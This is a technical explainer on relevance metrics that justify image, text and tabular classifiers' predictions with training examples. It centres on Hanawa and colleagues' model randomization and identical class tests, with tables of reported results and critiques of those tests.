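# Minimal requirements for relevance scores that explain predictions by training examples

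## How a relevance score turns training examples into an explanation

A similarity-based explanation supports a machine-learning model's prediction with examples from the model's training data. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "cat". The explanation is a second photograph, labeled "cat" in the training set, together with the claim that the classifier chose this label because its training included pictures like that one. Much of the appeal of such explanations is their familiarity, since people also reason from precedent, as when a doctor compares a patient with an earlier case.

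The hard part is choosing the second photograph. A training set holds thousands of images or more, and only one or a few of them can appear in the explanation. Researchers leave the choice to a *relevance metric*, a function R(z, z′) that scores how relevant a training example z′ is to the prediction on a test input z. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Criteria for Instance-based Explanation*, define the procedure like this. The training set consists of pairs, each an input with its label. A model receives a new input x and predicts a label ŷ. The metric compares the pair z = (x, ŷ) with every training example, and the explanation is the example with the highest score:

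z̄ = argmax R(z, z′), taken over all z′ in the training set.

The pair contains the label the model predicted, even if that label is wrong. If the classifier labels a fox "cat", the explanation has to account for "cat".

The procedure is one form of *training-data attribution*, which means tracing a model's behaviour, by any method, to the training examples behind it. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) places it alongside attribution to features of the input (which pixels mattered) and attribution to components of the model (which neurons mattered).

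The many existing relevance metrics can return quite different training images for the same photograph. The version of Hanawa and his co-authors' paper published in 2021 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, sets three minimal requirements for any such metric. The scores must depend on the model, the top example must share the input's class, and it must also share the input's subclass.

### Loss, gradient and Hessian

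A model computes its output with parameters, numbers that training adjusts. Hanawa and colleagues experimented with models ranging from 76 parameters to the 2.2 million of MobileNetV2, an image network. Training lowers the *loss*, a measure of error. For classifiers, this is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the example's label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

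The *gradient* of the loss on one example, written g(z) below, is a list with one number per parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss on that example rises as the parameter increases, so moving the parameters slightly against the gradient makes the model fit the example better. The gradient is typically short for an example the model fits well and long for one it gets badly wrong.

The *Hessian*, H, is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describe its curvature. The training loss can be pictured as a bowl with the trained parameters at the bottom. With one parameter and curvature h, a push of strength g shifts the lowest point by g/h, so the same push shifts it farther in a flatter bowl. With many parameters, multiplying the push by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, replaces dividing by h.

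Two operations compare such lists of numbers, or vectors. The dot product ⟨a, b⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors are long and point in similar directions. The cosine divides the dot product by both lengths, so it depends only on direction. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The choice between the two can change which training example ranks first. For the test vector (1, 0), the dot product gives the training vector (1, 0) a score of 1 and the training vector (3, 4) a score of 3, so (3, 4) ranks first even though the other is identical to the test vector. The cosine gives them 1 and 0.6, so the identical vector ranks first.

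### The metrics and what they measure

The table lists the metrics that the experiments compare. In the first three rows, φ(z) represents the input. It can be the raw input, the values in the network's last hidden layer, or the values in all hidden layers concatenated. F is the Fisher information matrix, explained below.

| Metric | Score R(z, z′) | A high score means that |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | −‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² | the two descriptions lie close together |
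| Cosine | cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) | the two descriptions point the same way |
| Dot | ⟨φ(z), φ(z′)⟩ | they point the same way, or are long |
| Influence function | ⟨g(z), H⁻¹g(z′)⟩ | removing z′ from training would raise the loss on z |
| Relative influence | ⟨g(z), H⁻¹g(z′)⟩ / √(⟨g(z), H⁻¹g(z)⟩ · ⟨g(z′), H⁻¹g(z′)⟩) | z′ affects z strongly for an example with its overall effect on the model |
| Fisher kernel | ⟨g(z), F⁻¹g(z′)⟩ | small parameter changes alter the fit to z and z′ alike |
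| Grad-Dot | ⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩ | one small training step on z′ would lower the loss on z |
| Grad-Cos | cos(g(z), g(z′)) | z and z′ call for parameter changes in the same direction |

Applying three comparisons to each of three descriptions gives nine metrics. The raw-input metrics use only the pixels and contain no information about the model, so Hanawa and his co-authors included them as naive baselines. With these metrics, a photo of a tabby on a green sofa may well score as similar to a photo of a terrier on the same sofa. The hidden-layer metrics compare what the network has computed from the two images, which is more relevant to explaining its prediction, but someone has to decide which layers to use and how to weight them.

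Gradients avoid that decision. In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) ask how much the output for one input changes when the parameters are adjusted to change the output for another. Let f(x) be a network with a single number as output. To raise f(x) by a small amount ε, we move the parameters by ε∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖², where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. The output for a second input x′ then changes by ε⟨∇f(x′), ∇f(x)⟩/‖∇f(x)‖². If this number is close to ε, the network can hardly treat the two inputs differently, since any adjustment for one carries over to the other. For a network without shared weights, the gradient is a list of all the activations inside the network, each weighted by its potential effect on the output, so the weights come from the network's own structure and a person doesn't have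 to pick them by hand.

Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos apply the same idea to the gradient of the loss. If training takes one more small step of size η on the example z′, the parameters move by −ηg(z′), and the loss on the test input z changes by approximately −η⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩. A large positive dot product therefore means a large drop in the test loss. Grad-Cos divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, so an example doesn't score higher just because its gradient is large.

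Hanawa and colleagues credit both metrics to Charpiat and colleagues, but they make a substantive change by using the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the output. Charpiat and colleagues object to loss-based measures because these depend on the training criterion as well as on the network. They point out that when labels are noisy, the loss gradients left at the end of training point in random directions. However, the loss includes the label, which the output gradient leaves out, and this is arguably an advantage when explaining why an image received one label and not another.

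The influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one training example had been left out. Deleting each example in turn and retraining would measure this directly, but it takes far too much computation. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an approximation from robust statistics. They give the example z′ slightly more weight in training and calculate how the optimum moves. By the bowl argument, the parameters shift by −H⁻¹g(z′) per unit of extra weight. Each of the n examples normally has weight 1/n, so removing one changes its weight by −1/n, and the test loss rises by about ⟨g(z), H⁻¹g(z′)⟩/n. Papers differ on the sign of the score. Koh and Liang put a minus in front because they measure the effect of *adding* weight, whereas in the table a positive score marks a helpful example.

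A two-class logistic regression, the simplest classifier of this kind, shows what goes into the number. With labels of +1 and −1, the score of a training example (x′, y′) for a test input (x, y) is

y · y′ · (1 − p) · (1 − p′) · xᵀH⁻¹x′,

where p and p′ are the probabilities that the model assigns to the labels y and y′. The factor (1 − p′) is close to 0 for a training example that the model fits and close to 1 for one that it gets wrong, so outliers and mislabelled examples start with an advantage. Koh and Liang describe the role of H⁻¹ as the "resistance" of the other training points. Where few other examples hold the parameters in place, a single one can move them far.

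Forming and inverting the Hessian directly takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n examples and p parameters. For MobileNetV2, the p³ term alone is about 10¹⁹. Koh and Liang avoid forming the matrix by approximating its effect on a vector. Even so, Hanawa et al. left the influence function and the Fisher kernel out of their MobileNetV2 experiments because the inversion took too long.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) proposed relative influence in *RelatIF* to reduce the tendency of influence scores to favour outliers. They ask which training example would most affect the test loss under a small, fixed limit on the overall change to the model. One version limits the change in the parameters and divides the influence by ‖H⁻¹g(z′)‖. The other limits the expected squared change in the loss and divides by the square root of the training example's influence on itself. The table shows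 the second version, which Hanawa's group used, in its cosine form. This form has an extra factor for the test input, which is the same for every training example and so does not change the ranking.

The Fisher kernel comes from a different tradition but closely resembles influence functions. Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels*, regard two examples as similar if slight changes to the fitted parameters affect the model's fit to both in similar ways. The matrix F is the average outer product of each log-probability gradient with itself, and its inverse rescales the comparison so that directions in which all gradients are large do not dominate. In a toy experiment with 1,200 points in a square and a logistic regression that separates red from green, a distance-based kernel picks the points around the chosen one, while the Fisher kernel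 takes the labels and the decision boundary into account. Khanna and colleagues used the kernel to build up a *set* of training examples that jointly represent a set of test predictions, penalising redundant choices. Later comparisons use the kernel without this selection step. Barshan and colleagues note that for models fitted by maximum likelihood, one can write the influence function with F in place of H.

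Three more methods will come up later. As Zhang and colleagues summarize it, TracIn adds up the dot products of training and test gradients over the steps of training instead of using only the final model. Representer points (Yeh et al., 2018) split a prediction into contributions from individual training examples, and Hanawa and colleagues treat their value as related to Grad-Dot. TRAK estimates a linear model that predicts the output from the list of examples included in training. It does this in a transformed space where the learning problem becomes convex.

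### Resemblance and removal

Relevance in these definitions can mean two things: that a training example resembles the input, given how the model processes both, or that removing the example would change the output. The same examples often meet both criteria, but not always. Suppose the training set contains fifty nearly identical photographs of one cat, and the test image is another photograph from the same series. All fifty resemble the test image very closely, but removing any one of them would barely change the output because the other forty-nine remain.

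Koh and Liang found the reverse in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression to tell 1s from 7s and measured the influence of the training images on a test image of a 7. Many of the training 7s were harmful, meaning that removing them would have made the model more confident of the right answer. The formula above shows how this can happen. Pixel values are never negative, so without H⁻¹ the product of two images could not be negative, and every training image with the same label would count as helpful. The inverse Hessian can reverse the sign, an effect that an inner product of the raw images misses.

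So a metric that works well for one question may look poor for the other. The ℓ2 and cosine metrics on hidden layers measure resemblance, and the Fisher kernel is also presented as a measure of resemblance, whereas the influence function and TRAK are meant to estimate the effect of changes to the training set. Grad-Dot falls between the two groups because it estimates the effect of one additional training step on an example, but gives little information about what would happen if the example had been missing from the start.

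Even the influence function only estimates the effect of removing a training example. Koh and Liang compared its estimates with actual retraining for a logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. But the derivation assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks do not have. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews later work that found discrepancies between influence scores and exact retraining in neural networks, and attributes them to the shape of the loss, random initialisation and the course of optimisation.

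### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and *plausible* if it convinces the person who reads it. An explanation can have one property without the other. Suppose a classifier labels a photo "cat". A training photo of a similar-looking cat, found by comparing pixels, may convince everyone even if the model relied on something else, such as a sofa in the image. A mislabelled picture of a dog may have pushed the classifier towards "cat", but few readers would accept it as a reason.

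How much this second case matters depends on who reads the explanation. Barshan and colleagues observe that the most influential training examples are often outliers or mislabelled, which helps a developer debug the model but leaves an end user unsatisfied. Earlier researchers had often judged relevance metrics by how well they find mislabelled training data. Hanawa and colleagues side with the end user, arguing that such examples are poor evidence for someone deciding whether to accept a prediction. Their requirements divide along the same line, with dependence on the model as a condition of faithfulness and agreement in class and subclass as conditions of plausibility.

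### What a failed test establishes

A minimal requirement is a property that a metric must have to be fit for explaining predictions, though a metric that has it may still be unfit. The approach comes from work on saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels a classifier supposedly relied on. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that visual inspection alone can favour methods that produce compelling pictures but are insensitive to the model. They identified changes that should alter an explanation and checked whether they did. Explanations by training examples are also hard to judge by eye. For a single photograph from CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, most of the metrics in the table return fairly reasonable examples, so a reader who looks at a handful of cases has little reason to prefer one metric to another.

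Such a test is useful because a metric can fail it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, presents sanity checks of this kind as good examples of experiments that could invalidate a hypothesis, in a field that has often relied on anecdotes. But a metric can pass two of the three tests without explaining anything. Suppose it gives random scores to all training examples and then adds a large bonus to those with the predicted label. Its top example will always have the predicted label, and its ranking will bear little relation to the ranking under a different, untrained model. Hanawa and his co-authors accept the point and say their tests cover only limited aspects of what a good explanation needs.

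Failing a requirement also doesn't make a relevance score useless for every purpose. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* describes ruling out a method's adequacy "for certain tasks", and Hanawa's group warns against discarding a new metric entirely because it fails as an explanation, since it might still be good at finding bad labels. People can also dispute whether a given requirement is necessary. Someone who wants to know the effect of removing a training example has no obvious reason to insist that the most influential example share the predicted class, and would treat a difference in class as a finding about the model. The requirement applies only to those who intend to show the example to a user as support for the prediction. *Position* similarly calls for tests of faithfulness that match the stated aim of the explanation.

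### From four criteria to three requirements

The proposal changed considerably between its two versions. The first, from June 2020, used the term "instance-based" explanation and had four criteria. The identical instance test and the identical class test were sanity checks that every valid metric should pass. The other two criteria measured practical utility. One was the identical subclass test, and the other required all of the first *k* examples, not just the top one, to share the predicted class. A metric passed the sanity checks if it succeeded on at least half of the test inputs in every data set, a threshold described in the paper as quite loose.

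The identical instance test was not kept as a requirement. It used inputs that were in the training set and that the model classified correctly, and it required each input's highest-scoring example to be the input itself. All the dot-product metrics failed, as did the influence function, the Fisher kernel and Grad-Dot, because a long vector can outscore an exact copy, as in the small example with (1, 0) and (3, 4). But the test was uninformative about the other metrics. Any ℓ2 or cosine metric passes by definition, since nothing is closer to an input than the input itself, and this includes the baselines that compare raw pixels and ignore the model.

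The ICLR version replaced it with the model randomization test, which compares a metric's rankings under the trained model with its rankings under a randomly initialised one. The test requires a low correlation between the two, which a metric on raw pixels cannot achieve. The ICLR version kept the identical class test, made the identical subclass test a minimal requirement instead of a measure of utility, and no longer included the top-*k* criterion among the main tests. It also added relative influence to the comparison and replaced a set of customer comments with news articles and two small tables of numerical data.

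## Experiments that replace the trained model with a random one

Suppose two image classifiers label the same photograph "cat". One has learned to recognise the animal's face, and the other has learned that the cats in its training set usually lie on green sofas. A metric that compares raw pixels returns the same training image for both, so it doesn't explain how either classifier reached its answer.

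Dependence on the model should be a minimal requirement for relevance scores, because a score that stays the same whatever the model has learned can't explain a particular model's prediction. The model randomization test of Hanawa and colleagues checks for this dependence in an extreme case, by comparing the trained model's scores with those from a random model that has learned nothing.

### The procedure

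The trained and the random model have the same architecture. For a given test input, the procedure is:

1. Score every training example under the trained model and rank the examples from most to least relevant.
2. Score and rank the same examples under the random model.
3. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings.

The Spearman correlation compares positions in a ranking and ignores the size of the scores. This is useful because gradients can be far longer in a random network than in a trained one, which would change the raw scores even if the order stayed the same. For n examples, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an example's positions in the two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose five training images rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 under the trained model and 4, 1,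 3, 5, 2 under the random one. The squared differences are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9, which sum to 20, so the correlation is 1 − 120/120 = 0.

A metric meets the requirement if the correlation is low. The correlation gives every position in the ranking equal weight, but the explanation shows only the top example. If a metric put the same photograph first under both models and ordered the other 4,999 images in unrelated ways, the correlation would be about 0.0006. The metric would pass, although the user would see the same photograph whichever model made the prediction.

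### Where the test comes from

Hanawa and colleagues took their test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, in which Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps for trained and randomised image classifiers. The test checks whether an explanation changes when the model's parameters change. In the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, an explanation based on the gradient with respect to the input always does, because that gradient is (w₁, w₂).

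For deep networks, they randomised the parameters cumulatively, from the output layer down until the whole network was random, and also one layer at a time, keeping the rest as trained. The networks included Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet, and smaller ones trained on images of digits and clothing. Plain gradients and GradCAM, a method that uses the last convolutional layer, changed as the parameters did. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, even when every layer was random.

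For two other methods, Integrated Gradients and the product of gradient and input, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. People could still make out the shape of a bird in the maps with several blocks of the network randomised. The rank correlation also stayed high when the researchers used absolute values, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

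Adebayo and colleagues proposed a second test, which randomises the data. They shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its explanations with those for a network trained on the correct labels. If the explanation of a diagnosis from a CT scan is the same for a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot depend on the relation between scans and diagnoses.

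Hanawa and colleagues adopted only the first test, and only with the whole network randomised. The second test, which uses a network trained on shuffled labels, would arguably suit explanations by training examples well. An untrained network differs from a trained one in almost every respect, including the length of its gradients. A network trained on shuffled labels has also fitted its training data, so a change in the ranking would be easier to attribute to what the network learned about the classes.

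### Results on six datasets

The experiments date from 2020 and 2021 and used small models. Hanawa and colleagues trained a logistic regression and at least one neural network on each of six datasets: two of images (MNIST and CIFAR10), two of text (TREC, which consists of questions sorted by type, and AGNews, which consists of news articles) and two of numerical measurements in tables (Vehicle and Segment). Apart from the much larger MobileNetV2, the networks had between 1,000 and 27,000 parameters.

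Hanawa and colleagues trained on subsets ranging from 423 examples for Vehicle to 6,000 for AGNews, and drew 500 test inputs at random. They repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the correlations. The CIFAR10 models performed much worse when trained on only 5,000 images, so they were first pre-trained on the full training set. The metrics then ranked only those 5,000 images, although the models had also learned from the rest.

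The table shows the average correlations for the neural networks. The last row gives the range for the influence function, relative influence, the Fisher kernel, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos.

| Metric | MNIST, CNN | CIFAR10, CNN | CIFAR10, MobileNetV2 | TREC, Bi-LSTM | AGNews, Bi-LSTM | Vehicle, MLP | Segment, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input, all three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
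| Last layer, ℓ2 | .15 | .05 | .07 | .19 | .07 | .16 | .62 |
| Last layer, cosine | .24 | .04 | .07 | .17 | .07 | −.09 | .60 |
| Last layer, dot | .39 | .04 | .05 | .25 | .07 | .85 | .61 |
| All layers, ℓ2 | .79 | .13 | .02 | .25 | .17 | .20 | .78 |
| All layers, cosine | .78 | .09 | .02 | .26 | .12 | −.01 | .77 |
| All layers, dot | .80 | .12 | .00 | .26 | .20 | .97 | .72 |
| Gradient metrics | −.08 to .05 | −.04 to .03 | −.05 to .04 | −.04 to .01 | −.04 to .04 | −.01 to .02 | −.01 to .04 |

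(A CNN is a convolutional network for images, a Bi-LSTM reads text in both directions, and an MLP is a plain layered network.)

The raw-input metrics necessarily score exactly 1 because they don't use the model. The gradient metrics stay within 0.08 of zero in every case, including with logistic regression. Oddly, the full results include correlations for the influence function and the Fisher kernel on MobileNetV2, although Hanawa and colleagues had left both out for that model, so those figures are best set aside.

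Results for the hidden-layer metrics vary widely. The cosine over all layers has a correlation of .78 on MNIST and .02 on CIFAR10 with MobileNetV2. The formula is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the networks and the data. A likely reason is that similar images tend to produce similar activations even when the weights are random, especially in the early layers, and MNIST images are simple enough for this similarity to matter a lot. Two handwritten 3s with the same slant will produce similar activations in both a trained network and a random one. MobileNetV2 is much deeper, and photographs of the same object can differ in nearly every pixel.

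### A pass mark without a number

Hanawa and colleagues did not set a numerical threshold for this test. They concluded that the all-layer metrics and the last-layer dot product had failed, because their correlations exceeded 0.7 on some datasets. They also concluded that the last-layer ℓ2 and cosine metrics had low correlations for all datasets and models. But on Segment, those two metrics had correlations of 0.62 and 0.60, which are not low. For ℓ2, the standard deviation over the ten repetitions was 0.15, so the correlation may well have exceeded 0.7 in some of them.

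Both last-layer metrics would have failed if the pass mark had been 0.5. The full results also suggest a much stricter standard by highlighting correlations between −0.088 and 0.088, described as the 95% range to expect when the true correlation is zero. Only the gradient metrics stay inside this range on every dataset. Whether the last-layer metrics meet the requirement therefore depends on the threshold, and the experiments give no reason to prefer one threshold to another.

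The range itself is also a little puzzling. Its half-width of 0.088 fits a comparison of two rankings of 500 items, since 1.96/√499 ≈ 0.088. There were 500 test inputs, but the rankings are of training examples, and CIFAR10 had 5,000 of those, which would give a range of about ±0.028. Some gradient metrics fall outside this narrower range, including Grad-Cos with logistic regression on CIFAR10, at −.05. A correlation this small has no practical importance, which is a good reason not to base the pass mark on statistical significance.

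A more useful test would be to train the same architecture twice from different random starting points and check whether the two models' rankings correlate clearly more with each other than with an untrained model's ranking. Without this comparison, a correlation of, say, 0.3 is hard to interpret, because explanations can disagree considerably even when the model stays the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six feature-attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

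### Which label the random model explains

The gradient metrics, unlike the hidden-layer metrics, need a label for the test input, ordinarily the one the model predicted. The two models in the randomization test will often predict different labels. If the trained classifier labels a digit "3" and the random one labels it "8", the random model's ranking could explain either label. Hanawa and colleagues do not specify which label to use in their definition of the test.

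The choice of label has a large effect on the correlation. Grad-Cos tends to rank examples with the label in question ahead of the rest, both under a trained model and with random weights close to zero. If both rankings use the label "3", both will therefore have the 3s near the top. Suppose that all the 3s come first in both rankings and that the order is otherwise unrelated. If q is the share of training examples with that label, the Spearman correlation is 3q(1 − q), which is 0.27 with ten equally large classes and 0.56 with four. For Grad-Cos with logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues report correlations of −.03 on MNIST, which has ten classes, and .04 on AGNews, which has four.

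Now suppose each model explains its own prediction. On MNIST, the random model's label matches the trained model's in about one case in ten, and in those cases the correlation is again 0.27. In the other nine, one ranking starts with the 3s and the other with, for example, the 8s, which gives a correlation of −3q², or −0.03. The average is 0.1 × 0.27 − 0.9 × 0.03 = 0. The same calculation for four classes also gives 0.

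The reported numbers thus suggest that the random model explained its own prediction, though this inference relies on simplified assumptions about the rankings. Using the true label instead would not change the argument much, since the trained MNIST models predict it at least 92% of the time.

If the inference is correct, the near-zero correlations of the gradient metrics are less impressive than they look, because part of the change in the ranking comes from explaining a different label. The label doesn't affect the hidden-layer metrics. Even a metric that combines random scores with a bonus for the predicted label would pass. Keeping the label fixed would be a stricter test, because any remaining change would have to come from the parameters. It would also better address whether the explanation for "3" depends on what the model has learned about 3s, which is what a user wants to know.

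### Noise does well, and some similarity is legitimate

Randomization tests have drawn much criticism since 2018, mostly for their use on saliency maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two kinds of evaluation. Guided Backpropagation does badly on randomization tests. But when they replaced parts of an image with a blurred copy, starting with the regions each method marked as most important, Guided Backpropagation was substantially better than plain gradients at finding the regions that mattered to the prediction. So were several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. The result held for three standard image networks.

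One reason for the conflict is that randomization tests give better scores to noisier maps. Many of them compare saliency maps with the structural similarity index, which depends on the maps' covariance, or how much they vary together. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps whose expected covariance is not negative, the expected absolute value of the index is lowest when the covariance is zero. Random noise has zero expected covariance with any other map, so a method that outputs only noise gets an excellent score, and adding some noise to a good explanation improves its score.

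The objection also applies to relevance metrics. If a metric gives every training example a random score, the expected correlation between its two rankings is zero. With 5,000 examples, the correlation typically deviates from zero by only about 0.014, and no serious metric can be expected to get closer to zero than that.

Hanawa and colleagues can reply that a metric that picks examples at random would fail their other tests, since it would pick one of the right class only about one time in ten on MNIST. This justifies using the randomization test to rule metrics out, but not to rank them. Their claim that correlations close to zero are ideal is harder to defend. A correlation of .02 is no evidence that a metric reflects its model better than one with a correlation of .15, since the first metric may only be noisier.

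How noisy the gradient metrics are is a separate question. Binder and colleagues point out that gradients in typical networks statistically resemble noise, but they mean gradients with respect to the input, whereas relevance metrics use gradients with respect to the parameters. Charpiat and colleagues' warning that loss gradients can point in random directions after training on noisy labels is more relevant here. Comparing two trained models, as suggested above, would also help, because a ranking made of noise would not be reproducible from one trained model to the next.

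Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful explanation should change only partly when part of a network is randomised, because some of the original computation survives. They kept the first twelve layers of VGG-16, an image network, and randomised the rest with five different seeds. Some parts of the images, such as grass and the surface of a lake, were irrelevant both before and after. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful explanation has to leave it out in both cases. In ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained noticeably correlated with the original scores after they randomised a layer. This network has skip connections, which carry signals past a layer, so part of the original computation continues unchanged.

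This argument has less force against Hanawa and colleagues, who randomise the entire network, but the architecture and the data stay the same. On MNIST, images of the same digit often have similar pixels, so a trained network that groups digits by shape will partly agree with any method that compares shapes. A metric that accurately reflects such a network will therefore correlate fairly highly with the same metric computed on a random network. The correlation of .78 for the all-layer cosine may be partly due to MNIST. If the metric ignored the model, its correlation would be 1.00 on every dataset, but on CIFAR10 it is close to zero.

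Binder and colleagues review earlier work that similarly found that some saliency methods failed the original tests because of the task, and that the same method can do well or badly depending on the model and task. Hanawa and colleagues nonetheless fail a metric if it has a high correlation on any dataset, reasoning that it can then return examples irrelevant to the model. This caution is reasonable when choosing a metric for general use, but a failure on MNIST or Vehicle is a weak reason to reject a metric for someone who works only with photographs and a network like MobileNetV2.

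Randomising the network in stages could make the test more informative. A catalogue of evaluation methods from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists versions that randomise all layers, individual layers, or successive layers from the top down or the bottom up. With an all-layer metric, randomising in stages would show whether the high correlation on MNIST comes mainly from the early layers. However, noise would still get a good score at every stage.

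### Useful scores from untrained models

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies how well attribution works for people who have no access to the trained model or lack the resources to train one. One experiment calculated attribution scores from randomly initialised networks, which the randomization test uses as its uninformative comparison. These scores were not worthless, which challenges the requirement that scores depend on the trained model.

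The experiments tested four methods: the influence function, TracIn, representer points and TRAK. The models were a logistic regression and a three-layer network on MNIST, and ResNet-9, an image network, on the cats and dogs from CIFAR10. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well a method predicts the outputs of models retrained on random subsets, and was computed with 5,000 training and 500 test examples. A second test flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 1,000 examples and checked whether the scores could identify the wrong ones.

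TRAK did clearly better than chance on both. Averaging over more random networks also improved its scores, as it does with trained networks. The influence function and TracIn were better than chance but weaker than TRAK, and representer points were close to random. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this goes against the theory behind several of the methods. The influence function, for example, assumes a model trained to convergence. Their suggested explanation is that gradients in an untrained network still point in directions that reduce the loss, and so contain some information about what each example would contribute to training.

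They then tested GPT-2, a language model with about 124 million parameters. They compared TRAK scores computed before and after fine-tuning it on WikiText-2, a collection of text from Wikipedia. The LDS was 0.182 before fine-tuning and 0.161 after, so fine-tuning brought no improvement. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on only the 60% of the training data with the highest scores. The two sets of scores led to similar results, both better than choosing the data at random. This is weaker evidence about random models than it may seem, because GPT-2 had already learned a great deal about language before fine-tuning, and only the dataset was new to it.

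In another experiment in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues attributed the behaviour of ResNet-9 using other networks as stand-ins, each trained on the same data. TRAK's LDS was 0.32 with a second ResNet-9, 0.28 with a deeper version of the same design, and 0.21 with a tiny ResNet-type network that had 1.5% of the parameters. It was only 0.10 with ResNet-18, which is about the same size as the deeper version but has a different layout. Training the stand-ins to imitate the target model's outputs made little difference. So the scores depended on the model, but largely on its architecture, which the randomization test holds constant.

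It does not directly follow that a good metric may fail the randomization test, because Zhang and colleagues did not report the correlation between TRAK's rankings under trained and untrained networks. Two sets of scores can each predict the effects of retraining moderately well and still have little in common, especially when the LDS is only 0.32 even for a trained ResNet-9. TRAK could quite possibly have a low correlation and pass the test.

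The experiment shows that scores can be informative without any contribution from the learned parameters. The LDS compares predictions with the behaviour of many retrained models rather than one particular model. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a limitation, since the LDS cannot show whether the scores explain a specific trained model. An untrained network with the right architecture may still contain useful information about what models of that type usually learn from the data.

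Suppose the two cat classifiers from the beginning of this section have the same architecture and training data and differ only in their random starting points, but one came to rely on the face and the other on the sofa. A separate, untrained network would give identical scores for both. Explaining one particular classifier's answer requires scores that differ between the two, so the requirement of model-dependence still applies for that purpose. Someone choosing data for a model that doesn't exist yet can use the untrained network without losing anything, because there are no learned parameters for the scores to reflect.

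## Experiments that check the class of the chosen example

A ranking can depend entirely on the trained model and still have a dog at the top as the reason for the label "cat". The identical class test of Hanawa and colleagues catches such cases. If the model gives a test input x the label ŷ, the training example with the highest score, (x̄, ȳ), has to carry the same label:

argmax R((x, ŷ), z′) = (x̄, ȳ) ⟹ ȳ = ŷ.

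A metric's success rate is the share of test inputs for which this holds. As in the randomization test, the published figures are averages over ten repetitions with 500 test inputs each.

The test compares the chosen training example's label with the label the network *predicted* for the test input, and ignores the input's true label. For example, an AGNews headline about IBM hiring more workers belongs to the class "science and technology", but the network predicted "business". Grad-Cos returned a headline about IBM's third quarter, labelled "business", and passed. The ℓ2 metric over all layers returned a headline about a legal settlement involving Microsoft, labelled "science and technology". This label matches the true class of the IBM headline, but the metric failed because the example doesn't support the network's prediction.

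### Why a dog should not explain a cat

In 2020, Hanawa and colleagues justified the requirement by pointing to how models learn. A network can recognise a handwritten 5 because its training included other 5s, so its answer depends heavily on examples of that class.

The later justification is about users. Tohoku University's (2021) press release on the ICLR paper gives the example of a system that labels a photo of a lapwing, a wading bird. People would find the label more convincing if the system showed them a very similar photo of another lapwing. They would not accept a picture of a dog as grounds for the label "cat".

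The first justification is true of a class as a whole, since a network trained without any 5s can't learn what a 5 looks like. But it doesn't follow that the single most relevant example must be a 5. The second justification applies directly to the one example shown, but it is a claim about how people react, so only user studies can confirm it.

### Success rates

If the classes are equally large, a metric that picks examples at random has a success rate of one over the number of classes. This is .10 for MNIST and CIFAR10, and about .16 on average over all the data sets and models. The average success rates were .996 for Grad-Cos, .888 for the last-layer cosine, .779 for relative influence, .701 for Grad-Dot, .372 for the influence function and .226 for the Fisher kernel. The table shows the rates for the neural networks.

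| Metric | MNIST, CNN | CIFAR10, CNN | CIFAR10, MobileNetV2 | TREC, Bi-LSTM | AGNews, Bi-LSTM | Vehicle, MLP | Segment, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | .10 | .10 | .10 | .17 | .25 | .25 | .14 |
| Raw input, cosine | .94 | .29 | .30 | .73 | .47 | .66 | .91 |
| Last layer, cosine | .99 | .78 | 1.00 | .89 | .85 | .74 | .97 |
| Last layer, dot | .67 | .20 | 1.00 | .93 | .89 | .26 | .17 |
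| All layers, cosine | .98 | .71 | .97 | .90 | .84 | .73 | .96 |
| Influence function | .09 | .10 | – | .29 | .24 | .39 | .15 |
| Relative influence | .82 | .12 | – | .99 | 1.00 | .96 | .84 |
| Fisher kernel | .10 | .20 | – | .28 | .32 | .31 | .15 |
| Grad-Dot | .30 | .71 | .26 | .49 | .76 | .90 | .30 |
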